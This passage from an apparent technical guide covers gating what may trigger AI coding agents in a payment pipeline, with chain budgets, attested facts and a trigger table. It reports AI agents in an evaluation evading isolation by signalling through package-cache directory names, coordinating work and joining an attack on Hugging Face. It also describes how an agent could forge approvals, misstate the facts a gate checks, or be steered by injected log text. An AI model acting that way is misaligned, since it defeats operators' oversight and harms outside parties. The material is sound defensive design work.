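In the project's demonstration, a scripted stand-in for the model first proposed a deployment while investigating an outage. The checker refused the link, nothing ran, and the second proposal contained only triage, a patch and a verification step. Another demonstration used a real model and a real bug. While the policy denied every link to the step that changes files, the model planned three read-only steps and left its findings for a person. After a person amended the rule, the same request produced a five-step plan that included the change, and the fix passed its test.

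Telling the model about the policy in advance probably prevents many refused plans. The checker provides the security, because it would have refused the forbidden link even if the model had not been told. GraphARC can also post a plan to a chat channel, where anyone may propose work but only a person's click starts it. Each click applies to one exact plan, so the button on a superseded plan no longer works.

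According to GraphARC's documentation, the checker approves a kind of step but often not the arguments given to it, and an agent with file tools in the program's working directory could forge the approval. Tymshare lost its billing records through the first kind of gap. The project is at version 0.1.7, and its demonstrations show that the gate works as intended in a few cases, but they don't measure how often it would stop a determined agent.

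Limits on individual runs do little to limit the size of a long chain. If every run may start three others, a chain ten links deep can reach 1 + 3 + 9 + … + 3¹⁰ = 88,573 runs, while one three links deep can reach at most 40. GitHub (2025) lets a run call up to 50 reusable workflows, nested at most ten deep. Its agentic workflows can dispatch only listed workflows and never themselves, but that rule alone doesn't stop two workflows from dispatching each other. A budget shared by the whole chain works better because every run counts against it, however the runs are connected.

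The system must also record who started the chain. In GitHub's agentic workflows, calling another workflow within the same run preserves the original actor's name, but dispatching one replaces it. If the payment service bars people from approving work they started, a dispatch partway through the chain could hide who started it, so the rule might not stop that person from approving the work.

### An alarm that starts a repair

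At Docusign, an agent monitors the company's systems and starts a workflow when it finds signs of an error, without waiting for an engineer to file a ticket. It hands the fix and the testing to a coding agent, then prepares the result for human review. Human reviewers remain accountable for what reaches production. Docusign's technology chief, Sagnik Nandy, described the arrangement in IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*.

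This is a sensible division of authority, since the alarm can start a draft but not a release. A false alarm then wastes some computing time and a reviewer's attention. Nandy gave no figures for how many of the fixes were right, so the example doesn't show how well the design works.

Internal alarms are safer than public reports because strangers don't write them, but strangers can still influence them. Error logs often record what a user typed, so a hostile instruction in a name field can reach the agent that reads the log. The payment service could send its coding agent an error code, a location in the code and a count, without the user's text.

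Outsiders can trigger a rollback by causing real failures. Suppose the latest release closes a security hole, and an attacker sends thousands of payments that are bound to fail. The failure rate climbs, the monitor correctly reports it, and the resulting rollback reopens the hole. A staged release to randomly chosen customers reduces this risk if the attacker can't tell which version an account has, because the bad payments will then raise the failure rate on both versions by about the same amount.

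### Who supplies the facts

A gate that checks every trigger can still let through one it should block if the information it checks is false. Suppose the payment service allows refunds under $50 without approval, and the agent that requests a refund also fills in the amount the gate checks. If the agent enters "$40" in that field but "$4,000" in the instruction to the card processor, the gate correctly applies its rule to the $40 and lets the $4,000 refund through.

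*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) presents a model called AAM/5C, in which one layer of a company's systems proposes an action, another decides whether to authorise it, a third issues the authorisation, and a checkpoint verifies the authorisation before the action is carried out. Goujon argues that no other layer can widen what the deciding layer allows, as long as intact components attest to the facts it receives. To attest to a fact is to vouch for it in a verifiable form, such as a signature from the system that measured it.

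The agent under judgement must therefore not supply the facts its gate reads, because it would then effectively share the power to decide. The refund gate should read the amount from the instruction that the card processor will receive, and a release gate should get the test result from the test system. The condition rules out, for example, the forged approval that GraphARC's documentation warns about. Goujon classes the claim as a reasoned argument without formal proof, and the book reports no measurements.

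Some facts have no independent source. For example, only the coding agent can report why it chose a particular repair. The pipeline can show that explanation to a reviewer, but it should never let a gate depend on it.

### Links that nobody drew

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking skills in an evaluation meant to isolate the agents from one another. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate, and about 700 went on to join an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the episode for METR in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*.

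The agents could install software from a shared package repository. It wasn't designed to keep its users' activity separate, and an agent that could install packages could also create directories in the repository's cache. The agents used the directory names as messages. One agent set up the main message board on the evening of 8 July. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours, and by 13 July they had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files.

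The messages also started work. One agent became a coordinator and sent hundreds of assignments, which other agents divided up and passed on. Of 30 randomly chosen agents, 9 had received work that traced back to this coordinator. The agents also developed their own conventions for holding and vetoing work. The counts are approximate because Wijk and colleagues relied on often unreliable AI agents to read most of the material, and because a small part of the activity was missing from their data.

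Any service that two agents can both read and write is a link between them, even if no diagram shows it. A policy that forbids a link from agent A to agent B doesn't stop A from leaving a message in a cache where B will find it. Cline's sorting job and its release jobs had no arrow between them but were connected in the same way.

The payment team should therefore list everything its agents share, including caches, package servers, logs, issue trackers and temporary folders. It can then give each agent its own copy of an item or make the shared copy read-only. The agents work on the same code, so they will still have to share some places. The team can at least make sure that no step starts merely because something has appeared in one of them.

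### Triggers for the payment service

The table applies these rules to the running example.

| Event | Proof of origin | What it may start | What it may never start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's bug report | Help desk's signature and a new event number | The read-only triage agent, then a draft fix on a side branch | A release, a rollback, a refund or a change to the tests |
| Coding agent's pull request | Code server's record of the account that pushed it | The trusted tests, on a machine without secrets, and the review agent | A deployment, or a workflow that the pull request itself has edited |
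| Coding agent's claim that a test is wrong | The same record, with the exact version of the test | Repeat runs of the test and a queued request to its owner | An edit to the test |
| Passing test run | Test system's signature and a hash of the tested code | A request for the engineer's approval | A release without that approval |
| Engineer's approval | Logged-in session, tied to one version | Deployment of that version | Deployment of any other version |
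| Monitor's alarm | Monitor's signature, a recent time and the version concerned | A rollback to the last good version and, if that fails, a call to the engineer | A release of new code, or a rollback past a security fix |
| Text in a shared cache, log or folder | None | Nothing | Any work at all |

The rules in the last column prevent more damage than the proofs of origin do. Suppose a signed report from a real customer claims that the engineer on duty has already approved an emergency release. The triage and coding agents may accept the claim, but the deployment step doesn't read reports and will still wait for approval from a logged-in engineer.

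A team that introduces such a table all at once will probably break something, because old pipelines often rely on triggers nobody remembers. GitHub's rules have a mode that records what they would have blocked without blocking it. After a week or two in that mode, the payment team would have a list of every event that starts work today and could decide which to keep.
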